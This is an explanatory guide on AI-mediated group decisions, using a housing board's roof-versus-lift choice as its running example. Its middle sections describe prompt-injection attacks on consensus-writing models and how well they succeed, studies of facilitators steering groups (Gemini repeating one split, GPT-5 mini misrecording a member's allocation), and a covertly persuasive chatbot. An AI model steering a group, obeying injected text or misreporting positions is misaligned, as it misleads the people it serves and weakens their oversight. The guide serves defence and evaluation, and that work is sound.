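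The assistant should show several possible compromises, because a single proposal from a supposedly neutral source can look like the right answer. It should state what people would give up under each one as plainly as what they would gain.

| Package | Who gains | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| A. New roof | Ana, Dita and Emre get the roof they want | Ben and Chen get no commitment on the lift or heating bills |
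| B. A bit of everything | Ben gets a more reliable lift, Chen gets some insulation and Emre gets his full reserve | Ana gets a repair instead of a new roof, and Ben an overhaul instead of a new lift |
| C. Roof now, lift next | Ana, Dita and Emre get the roof, and Ben and Chen get a dated promise | Ana, Dita and Emre lose their say over future savings, and Ben has to wait about three years for the lift |
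| No agreement | The board keeps £60,000 and all its options | The leak, the lift failures and the heating bills continue |

The ballot, like the table, should include "no agreement" as an option. If any member scores a package below "no agreement", the package isn't a compromise for that person, and the assistant should report this even if the package wins.

Members also need a chance to amend the packages, since they know things the assistant doesn't. Ben might accept C if the board spent £3,000 of the remaining £5,000 on the maintenance contract, so that Mrs Hall is never stuck for more than a day. That would leave only £2,000 in reserve, so Emre might lower his score. The assistant should list Ben's version beside the original and ask all five members to score both.

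## Protecting the assistant from participants who try to tilt it

A member can try to tilt the assistant in four ways: exaggerating a preference, repeating a point until it seems to have more support, joining under several names, or writing text that the model will treat as an instruction. Exaggeration, repetition and false names can fool a human chair too. Hidden instructions work because a language model receives its prompt and the members' messages as one stream of text, and may follow instructions from either.

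### Exaggerating a preference

Suppose the board has to decide how much to spend on overhauling the old lift. The five members want to spend £10,000, £20,000, £25,000, £30,000 and £40,000. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both £25,000. Ben, who wants £40,000, says he wants £60,000. The mean rises to £29,000, which is closer to what he wants, but the median stays at £25,000.

If the board uses the mean, the others have a reason to respond. At the extreme, the two members who want the least ask for nothing, the two who want the most ask for the whole £60,000, and the fifth asks for £5,000, which brings the mean back to £25,000. The board spends what it would have spent anyway, but nobody has stated their real view, and anyone who stayed honest would have lost out. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) warns against averaging people's reports when they care about the result and can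 misreport.

The median removes this incentive. Ben is already above the middle value, so asking for more doesn't move it, and asking for less can only lower it. This assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules under which members with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal amount. He proved that if such a rule treats members alike, leaves no way to help one member without hurting another, and gives nobody a reason to lie, it must be a version of the median. These versions differ only in the fixed ballots they add, which must number fewer than the members. For example, the board could add two permanent ballots for £0, which would lower the result to £20,000 and still give Ben no reason to exaggerate.

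Preferences about spending on a lift aren't always single-peaked. If Ben's first choice is £60,000 for a new lift and his second is £15,000 for an overhaul, he may regard £40,000 as a waste, in which case Moulin's guarantee no longer applies.

The medians can also add up to more than the budget when a group divides money among three projects. If three people each split £60,000 equally between a different pair of projects, the median for every project is £30,000, which makes a total of £90,000. Scaling the amounts down to fit the budget can make exaggeration worthwhile again. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 people divide a budget in groups of five, using either the mean or a scaled median. Only about 6% of votes were honest under the mean and 19% under the median. But in the two set-ups where one person could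 have used the scaling to get exactly what they wanted, nobody in that position did. When people knew one another's preferences, 89% of results under the median were efficient, meaning that no other division would have helped someone without hurting someone else, compared with 65% under the mean.

### What no voting rule can prevent

The roof, the lift and the insulation don't lie on a line, so the median can't choose between them. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a group in this position cannot rule out strategic voting. As Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, and lets members rank the options in any order. At least one of the following is true of every such rule:

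- The same member's favourite always wins.
- Some option can never win, whatever the ballots.
- In some situations, a member gets a better result by misreporting.

A board that wants neither a dictator nor a banned option therefore has to accept some misreporting. Before Dita changed her mind, the roof and insulation had two supporters each and the lift had one. If the board broke ties alphabetically, Ben's honest vote for the lift would have let insulation win. If he liked insulation least, he would have done better to vote for the roof.

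An AI mediator cannot avoid this, because the theorem also covers procedures with several rounds or a discussion (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2018, *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*).

The theorem does leave some ways to discourage lying. Members have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options, though they may have one when the board chooses which two options to vote on. The board could also draw one member's ballot at random and follow it. Members would then have no reason to lie, because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, but few boards would decide how to spend £60,000 that way. Some voting rules make it very hard to work out a successful lie in large elections, but that helps little here because three options allow only six rankings, and Ben can try them all.

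Conitzer and Walsh give reasons to limit strategic voting, even though it isn't always sinister. Badly informed voters cast less effective votes, and the group may never learn how popular an option was. If Ben votes tactically for the roof, the count shows no support for the lift. So the assistant should keep the poll of what members want separate from the vote, and shouldn't coach one member on tactics without telling the others.

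### Entering under several names

The median resists exaggeration but not extra ballots. If Ben uses two false names to vote for £40,000 three times, there are seven ballots and the median rises to £30,000. Some kinds of choice have rules that resist both, but Nehama and colleagues warn that these rules may pick an outcome extremely far from what almost everyone wants.

A partial defence is to make change harder. One rule in *Safe Voting* (2020) compares the median with the status quo, removes a fixed share of the ballots, starting with those furthest from the status quo in the median's direction, and takes the median again. If the status quo is to spend nothing, removing the two highest of the seven ballots brings the result back to £25,000. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), methods that use the status quo in this way can still let real voters bring about change when up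 to a third of the identities are fake.

The rule disadvantages honest people who want change. If nobody has cheated and the rule removes the highest of the original five ballots, four remain. The rule then adds a status quo ballot to break the tie, and the result is £20,000.

Five neighbours on a board don't need to check for fake participants, because they know who the members are. An open consultation is more exposed. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes AI-run personas that convincingly imitate real users and create an illusion of wide agreement. It recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement, but that could also flag a genuine campaign in which residents copy the same letter. Checking that each entry belongs to a real household is safer, although participants would no longer be anonymous to whoever does the checking.

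### Instructions hidden in submissions

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that an organiser can't stop hidden instructions by restricting access to the system, because participants have to write something. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), contains a later, larger version of this work.

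Gudiño-Rosero took opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments and replaced one person's opinion in each group with a hostile text. Seven small language models wrote group statements from the original opinions and, separately, from the altered ones. A classifier then labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the statement written from the original opinions matched the majority view.

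| Original statement | Text pushing for agreement | Text pushing for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% switched to agreement | 49.2% switched to disagreement |
| Disagreement | 58% switched to agreement | |
| Agreement | | 35.3% switched to disagreement |

Direct commands and texts insisting that no consensus was possible shifted the statements most, while emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics shifted them less. In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties also worked better than attacks that favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

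The percentages overstate the effect of the instructions alone. In an evenly split group, replacing one opponent with an honest supporter would also create a majority, and a good statement should reflect that. A fairer comparison would replace the opinion with a plain statement of the view the hostile text promotes. Still, one contribution among three to six shouldn't turn a majority's disagreement into agreement as often as 58% of the time.

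Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defences in place | Statements with the wrong stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspected instructions | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The second model caught 99.3% of the hostile texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about 10 points, probably because Llama often misjudged the majority even after the hostile text was removed. Training Llama to count helped far more. Giving it a calculator instead left the error rate at 29.6%.

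Even without an attack, the full set of defences changed the stance of about 15% of statements. Some of those changes may have been corrections, because the statements were compared with the undefended model's and not with the majority's view. A bigger concern is that attackers can study any published detector and write text that evades it. The experiments also left out attacks that look like computer code, and larger models may respond differently.

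### Defences for the board

The prompt can mark every submission as material to report, not instructions to obey. Models sometimes obey submissions anyway, so the model that reads them shouldn't also be able to send private messages, edit the record or close a poll. Members also give instructions for good reasons. When Emre writes "Don't list me as backing the roof without the reserve", he is stating a condition of his support, and a filter that deleted the sentence would misrepresent him. The assistant should show suspicious text to the person who wrote it and the agreed human contact instead of deleting it.

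Processing each person's messages separately limits the damage. The board's recap already starts this way, so a command in Ben's message can inflate his own entry but can't shrink Chen's at that stage. But some messages make no sense alone. To interpret "I agree with Ana", the model needs Ana's message, and her text can then affect someone else's entry.

Capping each person's weight deals with repetition. Every member gets one entry and one answer per poll, and a reason counts once however often its author posts it. The board might also limit each entry to three reasons, which would stop Ben from filling the recap by posting daily but would make a member with four good reasons drop one.

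A fixed rule outside the model should combine the answers. The board's assistant already leaves the counting to an ordinary program, so a message to the assistant can't add a vote. The Habermas Machine only partly does this, because a hidden instruction could affect the predicted rankings that decide which drafts members see. Generative social choice has the same weakness. However, a fixed rule is rigid, so a program can't count "yes, if £10,000 stays in reserve" unless the ballot offers that answer.

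Tracing every sentence to a source exposes claims that no member made, and claims about the whole board that rest on one person's message. It takes time, and it won't show what an instruction made the model leave out.

### Rerunning without one member

A leave-one-out check repeats the procedure with each participant removed in turn, to find out whose input changes the result. The table shows this check for the lift budget after Ben has exaggerated, when the mean is £29,000 and the median is £25,000.

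| Ballot removed | New mean | Change in mean | New median | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £33,750 | +£4,750 | £27,500 | +£2,500 |
| £20,000 | £31,250 | +£2,250 | £27,500 | +£2,500 |
| £25,000 | £30,000 | +£1,000 | £25,000 | None |
| £30,000 | £28,750 | −£250 | £22,500 | −£2,500 |
| £60,000 (Ben) | £21,250 | −£7,750 | £22,500 | −£2,500 |

Ben's ballot moves the mean most, but that doesn't prove he lied. If he had submitted his honest figure of £40,000, removing his ballot would still have lowered the mean by £3,750. Similarly, removing anyone from the majority in a 3 to 2 vote produces a tie, even if everyone voted honestly.

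The check is more revealing for a recap. Without Ben's messages, his entry should disappear and the totals should change, but Chen's entry should stay the same. If Chen's case for insulation becomes noticeably stronger, something in Ben's text was probably weakening it. The board can then replace Ben's messages with a plain statement of his position that he has confirmed. If Chen's entry is still stronger than in the original recap, the problem is Ben's wording rather than his view.

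Models also vary from run to run, so one comparison proves little. For a group of five, ten runs with everyone and ten without each member make 60 runs, which is manageable, but a group of a thousand would need 10,010. The check can also miss two members who plant the same instruction, because removing either member leaves the other's instruction in place.

### When the organiser tilts the assistant

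The person who sets up the assistant can tilt it more than any participant can. If Ana writes the prompt, she can tell the model to stress urgent repairs, and every recap will favour the roof without a suspicious message in the chat. None of the defences against participants would stop her, and a leave-one-out check would not detect the bias because her instruction is there in every run.

The remedy is to show members the assistant's instructions. The board's pinned post already contains the full prompt, but members need to know that the assistant is using it. Someone who disagrees with Ana about the roof should have access to the settings, and any member should be able to run the published prompt on the chat and compare the resulting recap with the assistant's.

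Publishing the prompt doesn't reveal a bias inside the model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) notes that developers can control the opinions a model expresses by training it further or altering its internal activity. The paper treats the AI as transforming the opinions people exchange, and examines how the direction of the AI's bias affects where the group's opinion settles. Running the same prompt on another company's model may expose such a bias, even an unintended one, unless both models share it.

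Publishing the prompt also has a drawback, since a participant who has read it can word contributions to get around it. The board should publish it anyway, because its best protections are confirmed entries and a count that anyone can repeat, and neither depends on secrecy. For larger systems that hold people's political views, Gudiño-Rosero goes further and argues that citizens should keep control of the models, code and data.

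## Measuring whether the assistant changes the decision

Even if Ben confirms that a recap reports his position correctly, he can't tell whether the board would have chosen differently without it. Finding out requires comparing groups that have an assistant with similar groups that don't. A Google DeepMind team made this comparison with real money in the charity allocation study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*.

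### Dividing $7,200 between nine charities

Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments with 879 participants in groups of three. Each group completed three rounds, with three of the nine charities in each. Members divided a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The average of their final answers was the group's decision. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the $7,200 went, so everyone had a reason to converge.

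In the first experiment, 68 groups tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short prompt. In the second, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini summarised what members had said in one round, and in the other it followed a list of six problems to watch for, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and mostly asked questions. Both prompts told it not to introduce its own ideas. The table shows averages per round in the second experiment.

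| | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in agreement during the discussion, in points out of 100 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in the number of messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

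Neither facilitator significantly changed how much members came to agree. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-list facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The fund received $712 from the second experiment. Ignoring the extra weight for groups that agreed closely, these shifts imply that it would have received about $65 more without any facilitators.

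### How solid the shift is

The researchers designed the experiments to measure agreement, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. The second experiment had nine charities and two facilitators, which allowed 18 comparisons. About one of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons.

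However, those p-values may be too low. The paper names the test it used, Welch's t-test, but doesn't state whether the test counted people or groups. Members of a group had just talked to one another and often gave identical final answers, so three answers from one group contain little more information than one. Each charity came up once per group, so about 75 groups considered it under each condition. If the test treated their 225 members as independent, a p-value of exactly 0.001 should be about 0.06. The paper reports the values only as "below 0.001", so the result might still be significant in a test that counts groups, but nobody can tell without the data.

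The comparison also used only the final allocations. If the groups that discussed the Global Fund for Women with a facilitator happened to like it less beforehand, part of the gap existed before the facilitator wrote anything. Subtracting each group's starting allocation would remove this problem.

Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal welfare charity in the first experiment. But every round of that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison groups without one must have come from the second experiment, which recruited different people. This makes the result weaker evidence than the one for the Global Fund for Women.

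The study gives designers a good reason to test for steering. It doesn't tell them how much steering to expect.

### How a recap can turn a proposal into an anchor

An anchor is a number that pulls later judgements towards it. The researchers think facilitators created anchors by repeating the splits that members had proposed. An unusual proposal looked more legitimate because a supposedly neutral party kept mentioning it.

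One transcript from the first experiment shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One had given 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. Another had given everything to the animals but offered to change, and the third favoured animals without mentioning numbers. Gemini mentioned the 40/40/20 split once, but mentioned the 50/50/0 split eight times in about a minute and a half, asked members by name whether they accepted it, and declared it unanimous. The person who had wanted 20% for the orphans gave way nine seconds after Gemini first mentioned the 50/50/0 split.

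The group might have reached the same decision anyway. All three members preferred the animal charities and seemed pleased with the result, and Gemini twice asked whether the orphans should get something. The researchers also chose this transcript as an illustration, so it can't show how common such cases are.

The other evidence for anchoring is mixed. The facilitators shifted allocations most for charities on which groups without a facilitator varied most. This fits anchoring, since there were more outlying proposals to repeat, but averages of widely varying numbers also differ more by chance. The largest shift came with the facilitator that mostly asked questions, not the one that summarised. Repetition in recaps is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although a question can also single out a proposal.

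A facilitator can also introduce anchors. In another round, GPT-5 mini opened by offering three ready-made splits, and a member soon adopted one. GPT-5 mini then kept averaging the members' numbers and asking them to accept the result. One member, who had asked for 20% for a rainforest charity, later wrote "go 40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest, but GPT-5 mini entered 40% for the rainforest in its next average. Time ran out before anyone could correct it.

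The board's Friday table already lists every option in the same format, so the greater risk of steering comes from the assistant's follow-up messages. If it asks "Could everyone live with the roof?", it should ask the same about the lift and the insulation. If members propose amounts, it should list each proposal once, with its supporters, and leave the averaging to a program.

### Feeling included and taking part

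Many people who preferred a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive. They gave this reason in 90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the problem-list one. The paper's abstract calls inclusivity their primary reason, but it was the second most common in the paper's own counts, behind structure and recaps (141 comments) for one facilitator and useful questions (134) for the other.

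Participation was about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. Members wrote slightly fewer messages with one, and the summarising facilitator wrote more words than all three members combined. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because acknowledgement and recaps can make a discussion feel inclusive without giving quiet people a larger share of it.

The illusion was weaker than the phrase suggests. When members rated each round, they felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The impression of inclusion appears only in their comments explaining which round they preferred. The paper also reports that members trusted the process more with a facilitator, but its published questionnaire has no question about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions.

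Message counts are also an incomplete measure. Emre could post as often as Ben and still have no influence if nobody answers him. Someone who posts once may feel included for a good reason, such as the recap stating his condition accurately. A test should therefore count messages, check whether others responded to each member's points, and ask members how they felt, because none of these measures can replace the others.

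### When an assistant persuades on purpose

The charity facilitators had no instructions to favour anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what a deliberately biased assistant can do. The researchers gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot for everyday use and, after four weeks, randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each participant's view.

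Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. The subject came up in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others.

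A secretly biased mediator could still do harm. Every recap the board's assistant writes is about the decision, so it doesn't have to wait for the roof to come up. In a smaller but more relevant test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

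The 21-point figure doesn't transfer directly to a mediator either, because it comes from private conversations in which nobody else could answer the chatbot. A mediator that openly campaigned for the roof would be breaking its rules in front of Ben. Still, a 21-point shift on a board of five is about one member, which is enough to reverse a 3 to 2 vote.

Timing may also matter. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the seven days before it. The researchers warn against reading these figures as causal, because people were not randomly assigned to have recent openings. But if the influence does fade, a slanted recap would do the most damage just before a vote.

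Members are unlikely to notice such a bias. People with the covert chatbot rated it as trying harder to persuade them, but only by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, a difference that is detectable among thousands of people but not in a group of five. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of what chatbots write, which is more practical than asking members whether the assistant seems fair.

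An audit also has to cover the model in use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 people and found that some were more persuasive than others. If the board's supplier replaces the model, the old test results no longer apply.

### What to compare the decision with

A changed decision doesn't prove the assistant did anything wrong. If Emre posts how many households pay late because the assistant invited him to contribute, the board may have good reason to change its plans. Unlike the hiring task by Córdova and colleagues, the board's problem has no right answer to judge the change against.

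A group without an assistant is therefore an incomplete baseline, because it may decide without learning something that one of its members knows. A group with a human chair is a realistic alternative, but chairs steer too. It would help to add groups that have no assistant but receive a fact sheet with everything the members know. If the assistant only brings out information, groups that use it should make much the same decisions as groups with the fact sheet.

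Suppose a developer gives many groups the board's dilemma and records how many choose the roof. These invented results show how to read the comparison.

| | No assistant | Fact sheet only | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant spreads information | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| The assistant spreads information and steers | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| The assistant steers without spreading information | 40% | 40% | 55% |

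The comparison isn't perfect. Whoever writes the fact sheet can slant it, so supporters of every option should approve the text. An assistant can also get people to think harder about facts they already have, which the fact sheet may not do. So a gap between the last two columns is a reason to read the transcripts before accusing the assistant of steering.

Everyone in the charity study read the same descriptions of the charities, so the assistant could not bring out facts that only some members had been given. Members could still contribute their own experience, as when one recalled that some rainforest charities had been "not very good". But the shift is harder to excuse than a similar one would be in a task where each member starts with different information.

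For an individual change of mind, four questions help to separate information from steering:

- Did the reason come from a member? Dita's came from Ana's message on Tuesday.
- Would the original message have had the same effect? Dita had skimmed it. If she had read it carefully and still backed insulation, the assistant's wording would be the more likely cause.
- Did the other options get the same treatment? If the recap gave Ana's best reason in full, it should have done the same for Ben's and Chen's.
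- Does the member stand by the change after seeing the original messages and the assistant's log?

A "no" to any of the four questions is a reason to investigate further. Four "yes" answers are reassuring but not conclusive, because people often don't know what influenced them.

### Swap tests

A swap test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the assistant's output changes with it. It needs no participants, so a developer can run it before anyone uses the assistant, and again after every change of model or prompt.

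AI companies use a version of this to test models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request made from opposing sides, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Another model rates whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. Newer models have since replaced these. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

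Anthropic tested its own models against competitors' and used one of its own as the main judge. GPT-5 agreed with that judge on 92% of the pairs it checked, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But models that agree can still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't fulfil the request. A mediator that turns Mrs Hall's situation into "accessibility concerns" has much the same fault, so a judge of this kind might miss it.

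High scores also leave most of a mediator's work untested. Anthropic tested single answers to short requests, mainly about US politics. A model can write an excellent essay for each side in separate conversations and still favour one side when it has to fit both into one recap. Anthropic also found that the system prompt can noticeably change the results, so the board should test its assistant with its own prompt.

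For the board, a swap test could have four parts:

1. Exchange two members' names throughout an old chat, so that Ana argues for the lift and Ben for the roof. The recap should differ only in the names.
2. Change the order of messages that don't reply to one another. The same reasons and conditions should survive.
3. Write an invented dispute in which two options have equally good arguments, then exchange the arguments. Any advantage should move with the arguments and not stay with the option.
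4. Add one extreme proposal and count how often the assistant mentions each proposal. This is the part most likely to reveal the kind of repetition in the charity transcripts, which exchanging names wouldn't.

The judge should count specific items, such as reasons, conditions and refusals, instead of giving an overall verdict on fairness. The developer needs to repeat each version, as with the leave-one-out check. Suppose the recap keeps Mrs Hall's situation in 19 of 20 runs when the argument appears under Ana's name, but only 12 of 20 under Ben's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But if the judge checks 50 items, one or two may well show such a gap by chance, so the developer should repeat the test on new chats before attributing the gap to the model.

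The reconstruction test and the leave-one-out check can use the same chats. All these methods compare texts, and only a test with people can show whether a difference between texts changes a vote.

### How many groups a trial needs

A trial with people should randomly assign groups to work unaided, with the fact sheet or with the assistant, and give them all the same problem and the same amount of time. Members should state their preferences privately before the discussion, so that researchers can measure how each group's preferences change. The developer should publish in advance which shifts count as steering, because checking every option afterwards will usually turn up a shift that looks like steering.

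The group is the unit that counts. Parisi and colleagues worked out how many they needed for agreement, with each group experiencing every condition:

G = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / d²

G is the number of groups. The effect size d is the average difference between a group's results under two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The significance level α is the risk of a false alarm. The researchers compared each of two facilitators with no facilitator, so they halved the usual 0.05 to 0.025. The power, 1−β, is the chance of detecting a real effect of size d, which they set at 80%. The two z values are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chosen α and power.

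For an effect of d = 0.19, which is small, the calculation is:

G = (2.241 + 0.842)² / 0.19² = 9.505 / 0.0361 ≈ 263.3

The study therefore needed 264 groups. It recruited 796 people, enough for 265, but excluded any group in which someone dropped out, which left 225. That reduced the chance of detecting the effect from 80% to about 73%. With the same dropout rate, a new study would have to recruit about 310 groups to finish with 264.

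Judging by the published standard errors, an effect of 0.19 is roughly 8 points on the 100-point agreement scale. The study could easily have missed a gain of 4 or 5 points, so "no significant gain" doesn't mean that facilitators can't help.

This calculation doesn't fit the board's problem. A group's first decision about the roof would influence its second, so each group can take part in only one condition. The outcome is also a choice instead of a score. If half of the groups choose the roof without an assistant, comparing two conditions at a 5% significance level and 80% power requires the following numbers of groups.

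| Share choosing the roof with the assistant | Groups needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,562 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 70% | 91 |

Detecting a shift of 5 points with yes-or-no outcomes therefore takes a very large number of groups. Asking groups to divide a budget, as the charity study did, gives more information per group. A developer will still need hundreds of groups, and a housing board can't run such a trial. The board can ask the supplier for the results, including how large a shift the trial could have missed.

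### What to record

A single score would hide the charity result, in which agreement hardly changed but the money moved. The developer should report four things separately:

- Outcome. How many groups reached a decision, how closely members agreed, and how many chose the right option if there was one.
- Distribution. How often each option won or how much money it received, compared with both baselines, and whose preferences lost ground.
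- Participation. How much each member wrote, how often others took up their points, and how much of the text came from the assistant.
- Perception. Whether members felt heard, trusted the process and accepted the result, with the same questions for groups that had no assistant.

The developer shouldn't average a good perception score with a bad distribution score, because an assistant that steers decisions is harder to remove when it is popular.

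The board has only one decision to examine, so it needs a different kind of evidence. It can hold a private poll before the first recap and another before the vote, then ask anyone who switched which message changed their mind. It should also log every message the assistant sent, with the time, the rule that triggered it, the text the model was given, and the versions of the model and prompt. The log should include messages the assistant considered but did not send, since withholding an invitation from Emre could matter as much as sending one to Ben.

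Someone outside the board should review the log without knowing which option won. Otherwise, a reviewer who likes the result may overlook the problems that led to it. Because there are so few messages, the reviewer can read them all, mark each one as justified or not, and count how many times the assistant mentioned each option without being asked.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including measures to reduce risks and ensure human oversight. Some assistants that help resolve disputes outside court fall into this category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions. The intended user must be a dispute resolution body, such as an arbitration institution or a mediation centre, in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The system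 must also be intended to help that body research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

The draft places the system outside this category if the outcome is a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. That would exclude much ordinary mediation, but the boundary isn't clear-cut because parties can sometimes ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable. The European Commission says that legal effects depend on national law and need checking case by case. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the category.

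Summarising may also matter more than designers expect. Under the draft's examples for courts, which also apply to dispute resolution, plain transcription falls outside the category, but that could change if the system also summarises or selects the key arguments.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for this category to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The guidelines were still a consultation draft in May 2026, so their wording may change.

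Under 2025 amendments to the EU directive on resolving consumer disputes out of court, a body that automates part of its decision-making must tell the parties, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. This applies even if the software doesn't count as AI.

A housing board in the EU that used an assistant to choose between a roof and a lift would probably fall outside all these rules, because it is making its own spending decision rather than resolving a dispute as an outside body. The law also offers little protection against accidental steering. The AI Act has another high-risk category for systems intended to influence elections and referendums, but it would not cover an assistant that accidentally shifted votes by repeating one proposal too often. Most groups therefore have to rely on their own rules for protection.

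### When to stop, and whom to ask

The board should agree on its stopping rules before the discussion starts, because afterwards everyone will know which option a pause would help. Besides each member's existing right to pause the assistant, these would be reasonable:

- The assistant stops at once if it reports a false count, attributes a position to someone who didn't take it, or discusses the options in a private message.
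- If the mistake appeared after the last recap, the board postpones the vote until everyone has seen a correction and had a day to respond.
- If the supplier changes the model or the prompt, the assistant stays off until it has passed the swap tests again.

A developer running a trial also needs a stopping rule, such as stopping if the results differ by more than 10 points from those of the groups with the fact sheet. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Someone who tests five times as the results come in, using the 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a shift that isn't there. Stricter thresholds for early checks solve this, but a few false alarms may be acceptable if they only pause the trial.

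Members also need someone to appeal to. The board has already chosen an outsider to take over when a dispute turns hostile, and the same person could hear complaints that the assistant is steering the group. That person needs the original chat, the full log and the power to correct the record, postpone the vote or call a new one, but should not choose between the options.

Suppose Ben complains that the assistant mentioned the roof in every question it asked after Friday. The reviewer can count the mentions, ask the supplier to run the same chat again, and check whether Ana's own message led Dita to change her mind. If the complaint is justified, all five members get a corrected recap and vote again in secret. A second vote can't fully undo the first, since people tend to stick with a choice they have already made. It also does little good once the roofers have started work, so the board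 should wait a week between the vote and signing the contract.
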